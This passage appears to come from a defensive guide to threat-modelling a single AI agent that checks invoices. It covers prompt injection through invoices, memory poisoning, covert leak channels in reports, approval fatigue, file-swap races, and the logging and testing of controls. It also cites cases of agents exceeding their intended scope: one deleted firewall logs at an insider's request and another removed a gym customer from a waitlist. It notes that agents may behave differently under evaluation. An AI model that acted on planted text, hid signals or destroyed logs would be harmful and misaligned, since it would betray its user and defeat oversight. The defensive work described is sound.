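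Ana can do more by reducing the number of different reports the model can produce. If a reader could receive any of M distinguishable reports in each period, one report carries at most log₂ M bits. The table assumes that ordinary code fixes the order, length, upload time and everything else except the status words.

| What the accountant receives | Most bits a day | Time to send 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
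| One of two words, every minute | 1,440 | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| One of two words, every hour | 24 | 10 days 16 hours |
| A daily list of 20 invoices, each "paid" or "overdue" | 20 | 13 days |
| One of two words, once a day | 1 | 256 days |

Batching helps only if the harness discards the intermediate values. If it saves all 1,440 lines and uploads them at midnight, the accountant still receives 1,440 bits. Delaying the same lines by a day doesn't reduce the rate either, but it hides the exact time of each append and gives Ana a chance to review the lines.

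A fixed format works best when code also computes the values. If the harness decides whether an invoice is overdue by comparing the due date with today's date, the model can change the result only by misreporting the due date, which Ana can check against the invoice. Neither measure helps if the report also has a free-text comments field, because the model could write the whole key there in one line.

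### State that outlives a cycle

Planted text lasts longer if the program saves it. Many agents keep notes so they don't have to start over each time, and the harness loads those notes into later contexts. Ana's report can also act as notes if the program rereads it to see which invoices it has already checked. Saving an outsider's instruction in the notes or the report is called memory poisoning.

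Suppose a planted sentence has a 0.1% chance per cycle of causing a harmful action. If it stays in the context for an hour and then disappears, the chance that it succeeds is about 6%. If the model first copies it into notes that the harness loads every cycle, the chance is 76% for each further day the copy goes unnoticed. Deleting the invoice doesn't help, because the copy remains. Dehghantanha lists prompts that reinsert themselves across sessions as a way to establish lasting control, and compares the files an agent leaves behind to web shells, programs that intruders hide on a server so they can return.

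Anthropic expects this problem to grow because agents carry more context from one session to the next. It lists product memory, instruction files, shared workspaces and the stored state of scheduled agents as places where an injection could survive, but gives no success rate for such attacks. Neither the CapScope experiment nor the 2026 test of malicious memory files measured how well a poisoned note could influence which files the model reads.

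Summaries create a similar problem. When a harness condenses a long history, a line such as "the invoice asks the reader to compare the total with payroll" can become "compare the total with payroll". The summary no longer shows that the planted request came from the invoice, so it looks like part of the program's own plan. Anthropic warns of a related mistake in multi-agent systems, where one agent may trust another's output more than the raw text it came from.

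A summary can also drop Ana's instructions. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model can't solve this by itself, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has. The harness should include her standing instructions word for word in every call, outside the text it summarises. If she gives a new instruction during the run, such as "ignore the archive folder", she should add it to the standing instructions or make it a validator rule.

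Ana can also limit what the notes contain. A table of invoice numbers, amounts, dates and statuses, with code that checks the type of each field, leaves almost no room for a planted sentence. If the program needs free text, the harness can record which files were in the context when the model wrote each note. Then, if she finds a malicious invoice, she can delete every note it might have influenced.

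### Permissions that outlive their reason

Approvals also stay in force after the things they cover have changed. In March, Ana might allow the program to read a folder of old contracts to settle a dispute. In June, she saves her divorce papers there, and the program can read them under a permission she has forgotten. The Docker Sandboxes flaw had a similar effect, because an approval for one version of a kit still worked after the kit had changed.

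An approval can also be broader than it looks. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex asked a user to approve a long command that would replace a word in one file. One option was to approve it and stop asking about "sed -i", the part of the command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option with only one file in mind could therefore approve later edits to other files.

Tools can change after approval too. Anthropic notes that a user can inspect a local tool and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change what it does at any time. If Ana decided to trust a remote invoice converter in March, she could not assume that it still behaved the same way in June.

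She can avoid most of these problems by recording what each approval covers. For a single file, the record should include its canonical path, the permitted operation, a hash of its contents, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches and the permission stops working. A hash is impractical for the inbox, whose contents change every day, but a short expiry still works for other folders. When a permission expires, the harness should refuse the next request and carry on with other work. It should not renew the permission automatically, because the expiry would then have no effect.

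Cancelling a permission may not affect a file that is already open. Linux normally checks file permissions when a program opens a file, so a process that already has a handle can keep reading through it. The executor should close each handle when it finishes with the file, and Ana should restart the executor whenever she tightens the rules.

### Why a person cannot approve every action

Asking Ana to approve each proposal would not fully solve these problems, because it would take too much of her time and she would make mistakes. At one proposal a minute and 20 seconds per decision, she would spend eight hours a day on it, including part of the night. If she caught 90% of harmful requests, an attacker who made seven attempts would have a 52% chance of getting at least one approved.

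Anthropic says people pay less attention to each permission prompt as the number grows. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, but that alone doesn't prove the claim, because most of the requests may have been harmless. To measure how well approval works, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful requests users approved. Anthropic also reports that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. That wouldn't work for Ana's program, because it runs unattended.

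In October 2025, Anthropic reported that adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Claude asked for permission only when it tried to go outside the sandbox. The same reduction would leave Ana with about 230 requests a day, or one every six minutes. That is still too many, but her task is much narrower than programming, so fixed rules could handle nearly all requests.

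It still makes sense to ask Ana about a few sensitive reads. She may know that a supplier really is disputing a discount and that checking the dispute requires margins.csv, which no general rule could determine. Zhong and colleagues recommend asking before sensitive reads because nobody can undo them. If the program asks about margins.csv once a month, Ana has time to think about the answer.

The request needs to show Ana the file's canonical path, who will receive its contents, and which outside files are in the context. The harness should write this text itself instead of using the model's explanation. Ana's answer should cover one read, and if she doesn't reply in time, the harness should refuse the request.

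An attacker might also try to wear Ana down by planting text that triggers repeated requests. The harness can prevent this by showing her only a few requests a day and refusing the rest. An attacker could then use up the daily limit and delay a legitimate request, but Ana can still open the file herself.

### Limits on the loop

Dehghantanha describes agents that repeat their cycle until they meet the goal, use up a budget or refuse to continue. Ana's program never finishes, because another invoice may always arrive. She can't rely on the model to decide when to refuse, so ordinary code has to set the limits.

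| Control | What it bounds | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle limit | The number of chances to fail | A failure in an early cycle |
| Byte limit | How much the program can read in a day | The theft of short secrets, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes |
| Spending limit | The provider's bill | Harm that costs almost nothing |
| Expiring permissions | How long a mistaken approval works | Misuse before the expiry |
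| Fresh context | How long planted text affects proposals | The program reading the same text again |
| Halt after repeated refusals | The number of guesses at a gap in the rules | A successful first guess |
| Outside stop control | How long the program runs after Ana decides to stop it | Harm before she notices |

The cycle limit is the easiest to justify. If Ana receives 20 invoices a day and each needs at most ten cycles, the program can start when a file arrives and run 200 cycles a day instead of 1,440. If p is one in a thousand, this reduces the chance of at least one failure in a day from 76% to 18%.

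A spending limit protects against what Dehghantanha calls "Denial of Cash", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill. At $8 per million input tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the 50,000-token file that cost $144 a day at an assumed $2 would cost $576 a day. Before each call, the harness should deduct the call's estimated maximum cost from the budget. It can return any unused amount after the call finishes.

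All these counters need to survive a restart. Otherwise an attacker who can crash the program with a malformed PDF can also reset its limits, and an automatic restart timer would make this easy to repeat. The harness should save each count to disk before it acts, in a folder that the executor can't change.

Starting each invoice with a fresh context reduces several risks. The context contains Ana's instructions, the relevant ledger entries and one new invoice, so planted text in yesterday's invoice has no effect today unless the program saved it or reads it again. The harness also sends less history to the provider. But the model can't notice patterns across invoices, such as two suppliers using the same bank account. Ordinary code can check for shared bank accounts, but it won't find patterns Ana didn't anticipate.

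The stop control should be a separate program running under an account that the executor can't interfere with. An instruction such as "stop if Ana says so" isn't enough, because the model might ignore it or the harness might lose it in a summary. A stop file in the accounts folder is also a poor choice if any of the model's tools can change it. The control should end the harness, the executor and anything they started, then prevent the timer from starting them again. It should also pause the sync program, which could otherwise upload a harmful line after everything else has stopped. Ana should test the control while the loop is busy.

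### How an attacker can use a halt rule

Suppose the program halts after five refusals in an hour. A supplier who doesn't want Ana to notice an overcharge sends an invoice with a note that leads the model to request files outside the accounts folder. The validator refuses every request, and the program halts at 09:19. Ana restarts it that evening, but the invoice is still in the inbox, so the program halts again five minutes later. Her invoices are going unchecked, even though every component has worked correctly and no secret has leaked.

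She can reduce the damage by stopping only the work on the suspicious file instead of shutting down the whole program. After five refusals, the harness moves the invoice to a quarantine folder, discards the context, tells Ana and continues with the next invoice. This works best if each context contains only one new invoice, because a proposal doesn't show which text led to it. With 20 invoices in the same context, the harness would have to quarantine all of them.

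The harness shouldn't block a supplier just because its name is on a suspicious invoice. Anyone can put a rival's name on an invoice, so an attacker could use such a rule to stop Ana from processing the rival's real invoices.

An attacker can misuse the other limits in the same way. One enormous file could use up the day's bytes or budget before the program reaches any other invoice, so Ana should set a smaller limit for each file as well as a total for the day.

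A sender with many addresses can still submit 50 malicious invoices. The harness could halt completely after, say, ten quarantines in a day, but this would let the attacker stop the program. Ana should probably accept that, since she can check a day's invoices by hand but can't take back a file that has reached an outsider. The alert should reach her by a route that doesn't depend on the program, such as a separate monitor that messages her if it hasn't received a signal from the harness for ten minutes.

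## A complete threat model for the example, and how to test it

Ana would probably leave something out if she wrote her threat model from memory. There are several systematic methods for finding threats, but each is good at finding only some kinds.

### Three ways to find threats

Using STRIDE, Ana looks for the six kinds of failure at each of the six boundaries, 36 combinations in all. When she considers tampering at B5, she asks who could change a file between the check and the read, and so finds the swapped bank statement.

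An attack tree works backwards from a result the attacker wants. The result is the root, and each branch is a way to reach it. Suppose the root is "a supplier learns Ana's margins". One branch needs four steps:

planted note in the context AND read of margins.csv AND append to the report AND supplier sees the report

The rules permit both the read and the append, so someone who reviews each separately could approve both. The tree shows them together. It also shows where to intervene, because blocking any one step breaks that branch. Dehghantanha draws similar graphs, labels each arrow with the attacker's technique and its precondition, and marks the arrows that a defence could cut.

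Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent follows a planted instruction to copy cloud keys from the logs of a failed software build into a public comment. The agent uses two tools to do this, and both work as designed.

Catalogues list threats that other people have already found. In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), a volunteer security community, published a list of ten risks for agents, which more than 100 people contributed to. Giskard (2025) lists all ten, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, unexpected code execution, and memory and context poisoning. "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" doesn't apply to Ana, who has only one agent, but memory poisoning does if her program keeps notes.

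The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the marketplace where agents interact. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, lists threats for each layer and then looks for attacks that cross layers. The threats listed for the monitoring layer include logs that leak data and attackers who alter logs. Ana's diagram has no log, so she could easily have missed both.

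| Method | A threat it finds in Ana's program | A threat it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE at each boundary | Somebody swaps a file after the check | Planted text in the program's notes, which the diagram doesn't show |
| Attack tree for leaked margins | Four steps that together reveal the margins | An enormous file that stops the checks, because it doesn't lead to a leak |
| OWASP's list | Planted text in the program's notes | A design mistake specific to Ana, such as leaving payroll in the permitted folder |
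| MAESTRO | A log that leaks file contents | The swapped file, which its lists don't mention |

Huang argues that STRIDE doesn't cover attacks on machine learning and isn't good for modelling autonomous behaviour. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* adds that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, so no single diagram symbol fits it. This is less of a problem for Ana because she drew the model, harness, validator and executor separately. It would be harder to avoid if several agents passed work to each other. Bishop Fox expects people to use both methods. Ana can do so with little extra work by starting with STRIDE, using the catalogues to find gaps, and drawing trees for the results she fears most.

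### Scope and assumptions

The threat model covers everything in Ana's diagram, plus a log and a tool that converts scanned invoices to text. Ana has moved payroll out of the accounts folder because the task never needs it. She has kept margins.csv there because some supplier disputes require it.

She assumes that the model can produce any output and that any file in the inbox may be hostile. She also assumes that the operating system enforces its permissions and that no malicious program is already running under her account. The provider may see invoices and margins, but the accountant may see only invoices. Her threat model does not cover theft of the unlocked laptop or break-ins at the accountant's office.

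### Fourteen threats, ranked

The number in the first column is the threat's rank.

| Rank and boundary | Threat | Asset | STRIDE category | Precondition | Control | Component trusted | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (B5) | A malformed scan runs code in the converter | Every file the converter can read | Elevation of privilege | A flaw in the converter | One open invoice, no network | Kernel, sandbox rules | False text for that invoice |
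| 2 (B4) | A proposal names a private file | SSH key, payroll | Elevation of privilege | None: any output could do it | Path check; separate account for the executor | Validator, kernel | Private files with loose permissions |
| 3 (B5) | Somebody swaps a file after the check | SSH key, payroll | Tampering | An outsider can change a synced folder | Open through a folder handle, then check | Kernel | Contents that change during the read |
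| 4 (B2) | A loader or preview skips the validator | SSH key, payroll | Information disclosure | A link in a folder the harness reads | One guarded function for opening files | Harness | A new loader in an update |
| 5 (B3) | A planted setting redirects calls to the model | Context, API key | Spoofing | Outsiders can change the settings | Fixed address and key in protected settings | Harness, file permissions | A break-in at the provider |
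| 6 (B6) | The model copies margins into the report | margins.csv | Information disclosure | A planted note or a model error | Labels; fixed-format report | Exit check | A figure in a permitted field |
| 7 (B6) | Wording or order carries a hidden signal | Everything in the context | Information disclosure | A sender and a reader who share a code | Ordinary code sorts and words the report | Report code | About 20 bits a day |
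| 8 (B3) | The provider keeps what it receives | Everything the program reads | Information disclosure | None | Fewer reads; short retention | Provider | The provider's copies |
| 9 (B5) | The executor alters the log | Evidence of what happened | Repudiation | Write access to the log | Separate account; copy on another machine | Log writer | False new entries |
| 10 (B1) | A stranger uses a supplier's name | Money, report | Spoofing | An email address | Compare bank details with the ledger; confirm changes by phone | Ledger, Ana | A false bill from the real supplier |
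| 11 (B2) | Planted text makes the model misreport an amount | Report | Tampering | A hostile invoice | Ordinary code checks amounts against the invoice | Comparison code | Scans that the code misreads |
| 12 (B2) | Planted text survives in the notes | Later proposals | Tampering | Free-text notes | Typed fields; fresh context | Harness | The program reads the same file again |
| 13 (B2) | A huge file uses up the budget | Invoice checks, money | Denial of service | A large file | Limits for each file and each day | Harness | Many small files |
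| 14 (B4) | Repeated refusals halt the program | Invoice checks | Denial of service | A note that triggers bad requests | Quarantine of one invoice | Harness | A sender with many addresses |

Ana ranks irreversible harm above harm she can repair. The top four threats can expose her employees' pay records, which she can't make secret again, or a key that somebody might use before she replaces it. The next four can reveal business data. An altered log does no direct damage, but without a reliable log she might not know which credentials to replace. She or her accountant can catch a false invoice before paying it, and she can check invoices by hand if the program stops.

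Reversibility deserves separate attention. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list. The harm was small, but the assistant couldn't undo it, and it affected someone who had never used the assistant.

### Why the ranking has no probabilities

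Many risk assessments score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A rare theft of the SSH key would score 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a daily nuisance at 5 × 1 = 5. Using real probabilities avoids the tie but requires numbers that Ana doesn't have. If a theft would cost her $50,000 and its annual probability is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, her expected annual loss is between $5 and $5,000, so the result depends mostly on which probability she guesses.

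Attackers also adapt, so a low estimate of likelihood stops being accurate once somebody discovers an easy method. Snyk argues that if likelihood can never reach zero, developers have to limit impact instead. That is good advice about what a model might propose, but the likelihood of an action can be zero if the executor has no permission to perform it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), published jointly with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Ana can judge likelihood from each threat's preconditions instead of inventing a number. Anyone with an email address can impersonate a supplier, while the file swap requires access to a synced folder and good timing. If two threats would do similar harm, she should first fix the one whose preconditions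 are easier to meet.

### Four designs

The simplest design relies on the validator alone, with the executor running under Ana's account. The other three designs put every part of the program that opens files, including the converter, in a process that can access only the accounts folder. In the table, "closes" means the threat can't succeed as long as the trusted components work, whatever the model outputs.

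| Design | Closes | Reduces | Leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator alone | 2 | None | 1, 3–14 | Very little |
| Validator and confined process | 2–4 | 1, 9 | 5–8, 10–14 | Ana has to copy in any outside file the task needs |
| The same, with restricted egress | 2–5 | 1, 7, 9 | 6, 8, 10–14 | No web lookups; a plain-text report |
| Confined local model with no network and a fixed-format report | 2–5, 8 | 1, 6, 7, 9, 11–13 | 10, 14 | Possibly a weaker model; no comments on anything unusual |

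Confining the process gives the largest improvement for the least inconvenience. A mistake in the path check then no longer exposes the SSH key. Confinement reduces the risk from a malformed scan but doesn't remove it, because code running in the converter can still read the whole accounts folder. Ana can remove that risk in any design by letting the converter read only one invoice and blocking its network access.

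Restricting egress stops the program from contacting an attacker's server, but it can't stop the model from copying margins into the report, which is supposed to leave the laptop. Using a local model doesn't solve this problem either. In the last design, most of the protection comes from the report's fixed format, which has no field for margins.

That suggests a fifth design, which keeps the hosted model and restricted egress but uses the fixed-format report. Compared with the third design, it reduces the risks from copied margins, hidden signals, misreported amounts and poisoned notes (if the report also serves as the program's notes). Ana would still have to accept that the provider receives her accounts. She would also lose the model's comments on odd invoices unless the program saved them in a file that doesn't sync.

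Snyk also recommends Meta's "Rule of Two", which warns against a combination like the lethal trifecta, but with the ability to make any change at all as the third element. Every design here breaks the rule because the program appends to a report, so Ana is relying on limits on each element.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this excludes Ana's program, because even without payroll it reads private business records. The agencies also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work. For someone with 20 invoices a day, a plan written in advance, with a model used only to extract amounts and dates, may be better than any of the agent designs.

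### Turning controls into claims

A control such as "the validator checks paths" is hard to test because it doesn't specify a result, so Ana rewrites each control as a claim that a single observation could disprove.

| Claim | Test | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal opens a file outside the accounts folder | Send hostile proposals and swap files during reads | The operating system records another file being opened |
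| No file's text enters the context without the validator's approval | Put links to marked files wherever the harness looks at startup | A marker appears in a call to the model |
| Only the harness can connect to the internet, and only to the provider | Try web requests, name lookups and ping from each process, before and after a restart | Any of them gets through |
| Every line of the report fits the fixed format | Send hostile text to the append tool | Free text appears in the report |
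| The executor can't change an old log entry | Try to edit, shorten and delete the log from its account | The log changes |

The first claim extends the one about the SSH key to every file outside the accounts folder. If A is the set of files in that folder, the files the executor opens must satisfy, for every proposal p and every disk state d that an outsider could bring about,

F(p, d) ⊆ A

### Replacing the model with a generator

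To test this claim, Ana disconnects the model and sends proposals from a generator to the same parser. At an assumed 1,000 proposals a second, she can test 86.4 million a day, compared with 1,440 from the live program. The generator can also produce requests that the model would almost never make.

A useful generator starts with valid proposals and changes one part at a time. It adds "..", doubles a field, inserts a null character, or replaces the file with a link, pipe, device or hard link. It should also send sequences of proposals, because some flaws appear only after an earlier request has changed something. Random text is a poor test because nearly all of it fails to parse. Even if only the path were random, the chance of producing the 25 characters of /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519 from an alphabet of 40 would be about one in 10⁴⁰.

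The test has to check the result independently of the validator. If it used the validator's log to decide which file was opened, it could miss a mistake in the validator. Ana should use the operating system's record of opened files instead.

Ana also needs to know that the test can detect a failure. If she runs it against the faulty validator that checks only how a path begins and it doesn't report failures immediately, the test is broken. Huang's analysis of OpenClaw describes a similar problem, in which a security check may fail to reach the service it is testing and leave users falsely confident. Ana should also confirm that ordinary invoices still open, because a validator that refuses everything would pass every hostile test.

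### Marked dummy secrets

A marked secret, or canary, is a fake credential or record that contains a long random string. Ana puts a different one in each place the program shouldn't read, such as the .ssh folder, the payroll folder and the environment variables of another program. She then runs the tests and searches for the strings in everything that leaves the program, including calls to the provider, the report, logs and crash reports. If a string turns up, she can tell which place it leaked from.

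She should put another marker in an ordinary invoice. It should appear in the next call to the provider, and if her search doesn't find it there, the search isn't working. The program may read margins.csv, so she looks for that file's marker only in the report and other places the accountant can see.

A marker can leave in a form that a simple search misses, for example if the program compresses it, splits it across lines or encodes it in the order of a list. Ana can search for common encodings but not for every possible code. Finding a marker proves that a leak occurred, but finding none is weaker evidence that nothing leaked.

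Ana can leave the markers in place after testing. If one of the fake credentials belongs to an account that does nothing except raise an alarm, she will find out when somebody tries to use it.

### Changing files during a read

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the file swap. If the gap between check and use lasts three milliseconds and Ana swaps the file at a random moment in each one-minute cycle, each swap has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the gap. After 300 attempts, she would have only a 1.5% chance of finding the flaw.

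She can do better by adding a pause to a test version of the program. The program stops after the check, she replaces the file with a link to a marked secret, and the program continues. A flawed executor will return the marker every time. She should repeat this at every step between receiving the proposal and finishing the read, and swap parent folders as well as files. Other tests can make a file grow while the program reads it, or fill the disk so the program can't write to its log. In each case the program should stay within its limits or refuse.

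The same method works for permissions. In another of Snyk's examples, one agent grants a contractor access to a confidential report and another agent revokes it about 1.7 seconds later, but the contractor downloads the report in between. If Ana's program used temporary permissions, she would need to test a read at the moment a permission expires.

### What 300 clean trials show

Tests with the real model are still necessary for claims about its behaviour, such as "a planted note doesn't get the model to propose reading margins.csv". Suppose Ana runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^300. The 3/n rule takes as its upper bound the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For n trials,

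(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. With 300 trials, the bound is just under 1%. At 1,440 cycles a day, a rate of 1% would mean about 14 failures daily if every cycle resembled the trials. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The formula also requires independent trials. If Ana wrote ten hostile invoices and ran each one 30 times, she would have 300 results but only ten different attacks. If each invoice either always worked or never worked, the repetitions would add nothing, and the bound on the share of such invoices that succeed would be 26%. If she changed her instructions after a failure, she would need to test them on invoices she hadn't used when making the change, because a clean result on the same invoices wouldn't be new evidence.

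Even a well-run test covers only the kinds of cases it sampled. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance says evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and "only partially capture real-world deployment conditions". It also warns that agents may behave differently during evaluations, so a low failure rate in testing may not hold in normal use.

A generator has the same statistical limit. Even after ten million refused proposals, the next one could succeed, and an attacker needs only one success.

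A claim enforced by construction rests on an argument about how the mechanism works. If the executor's account has no permission to open the SSH key, the kernel refuses every request for it, including requests that nobody tested. Ana then has to check the assumptions. She can log in as the executor and try to open every file on the disk. A program could create a private file with loose permissions the next day, so she should repeat the test on a schedule. SharedRoot shows why she should also test from an administrator account if hostile code might gain that access.

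No system design can guarantee that the model notices every overdue invoice. Ana can rely only on the measured rate at which it notices them and on her own occasional checks.

### What to log, and where

To reconstruct what happened, Ana needs more than the validator's record of each decision. Each entry should also include:

- the time, and the versions of the model, harness and rules
- the names of the files in the context
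- the file actually opened and the number of bytes read
- the destination and size of anything the program sent
- the model's explanation, in a separate field marked as unverified

At one kilobyte a cycle, this takes up about 526 megabytes a year. The joint guidance suggests looking for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. Ana could use ordinary code to flag any entry where the executor opened a different file from the one named in the explanation.

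The log shouldn't contain file contents, or it would become another copy of everything the program reads. Even a hash can reveal a short value. If a file contains only a salary below 131,072, someone can hash every possible salary and find the match. Ana can prevent this by using HMAC with a secret key instead of an ordinary hash.

The agent also must not be able to change the log. In one scenario in the joint guidance, a malicious insider asks a software update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

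Ana can run a small log writer under its own account. The validator and executor send it entries through a one-way channel, and it can only add them to the end. If it stops responding, the program refuses further reads. Each entry also includes a hash that depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the new entry and H is a hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. An intruder who controlled the log writer could recalculate them all, so Ana should send the latest hash to another machine every hour. Huang likewise recommends sending logs elsewhere and signing them. None of this prevents a compromised executor from sending false entries, but she can compare them with the operating system's own record.

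The program's tools shouldn't be able to read the log either. Refused proposals in the log can contain an outsider's words, and reading them would put the planted text back into the model's context.

### Changes that reopen the model

In another scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only when first deploying it. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool inherits the procurement agent's privileges. The guidance recommends repeating evaluations when an agent's model, tools or access to resources change.

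| Change | What Ana has to review |
|---|---|
| New model | Every measured rate, starting again from zero trials; claims about the executor still hold |
| New tool | What it can open, change or contact, and whether its output can carry an outsider's text |
| New mount | Every file the executor can now open |
| New data source | Who can write to it, and who may read what it contains |
| New reader of the report | Every label, and the threats at B6 |

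Small details in a tool's design can greatly change how much the model can leak. Suppose Ana wants a tool that looks up exchange rates. If the tool accepts one of 30 currency codes and always contacts the same service, each request can reveal at most about five bits through the choice of code, plus whatever its timing reveals. If it accepts any web address, the model can put a supplier's bank details in the address and send them anywhere. This version adds a new boundary to the diagram and undoes the egress restriction.

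Some changes happen without Ana doing anything. A sync program can add a shared folder, and a provider can update a model under the same name. At startup, the harness can compare its tools, mounts, rules and model version with a saved list and stop if anything differs. This check might miss a silent model update, so she should also rerun a fixed set of planted invoices every week and investigate any change in the results.
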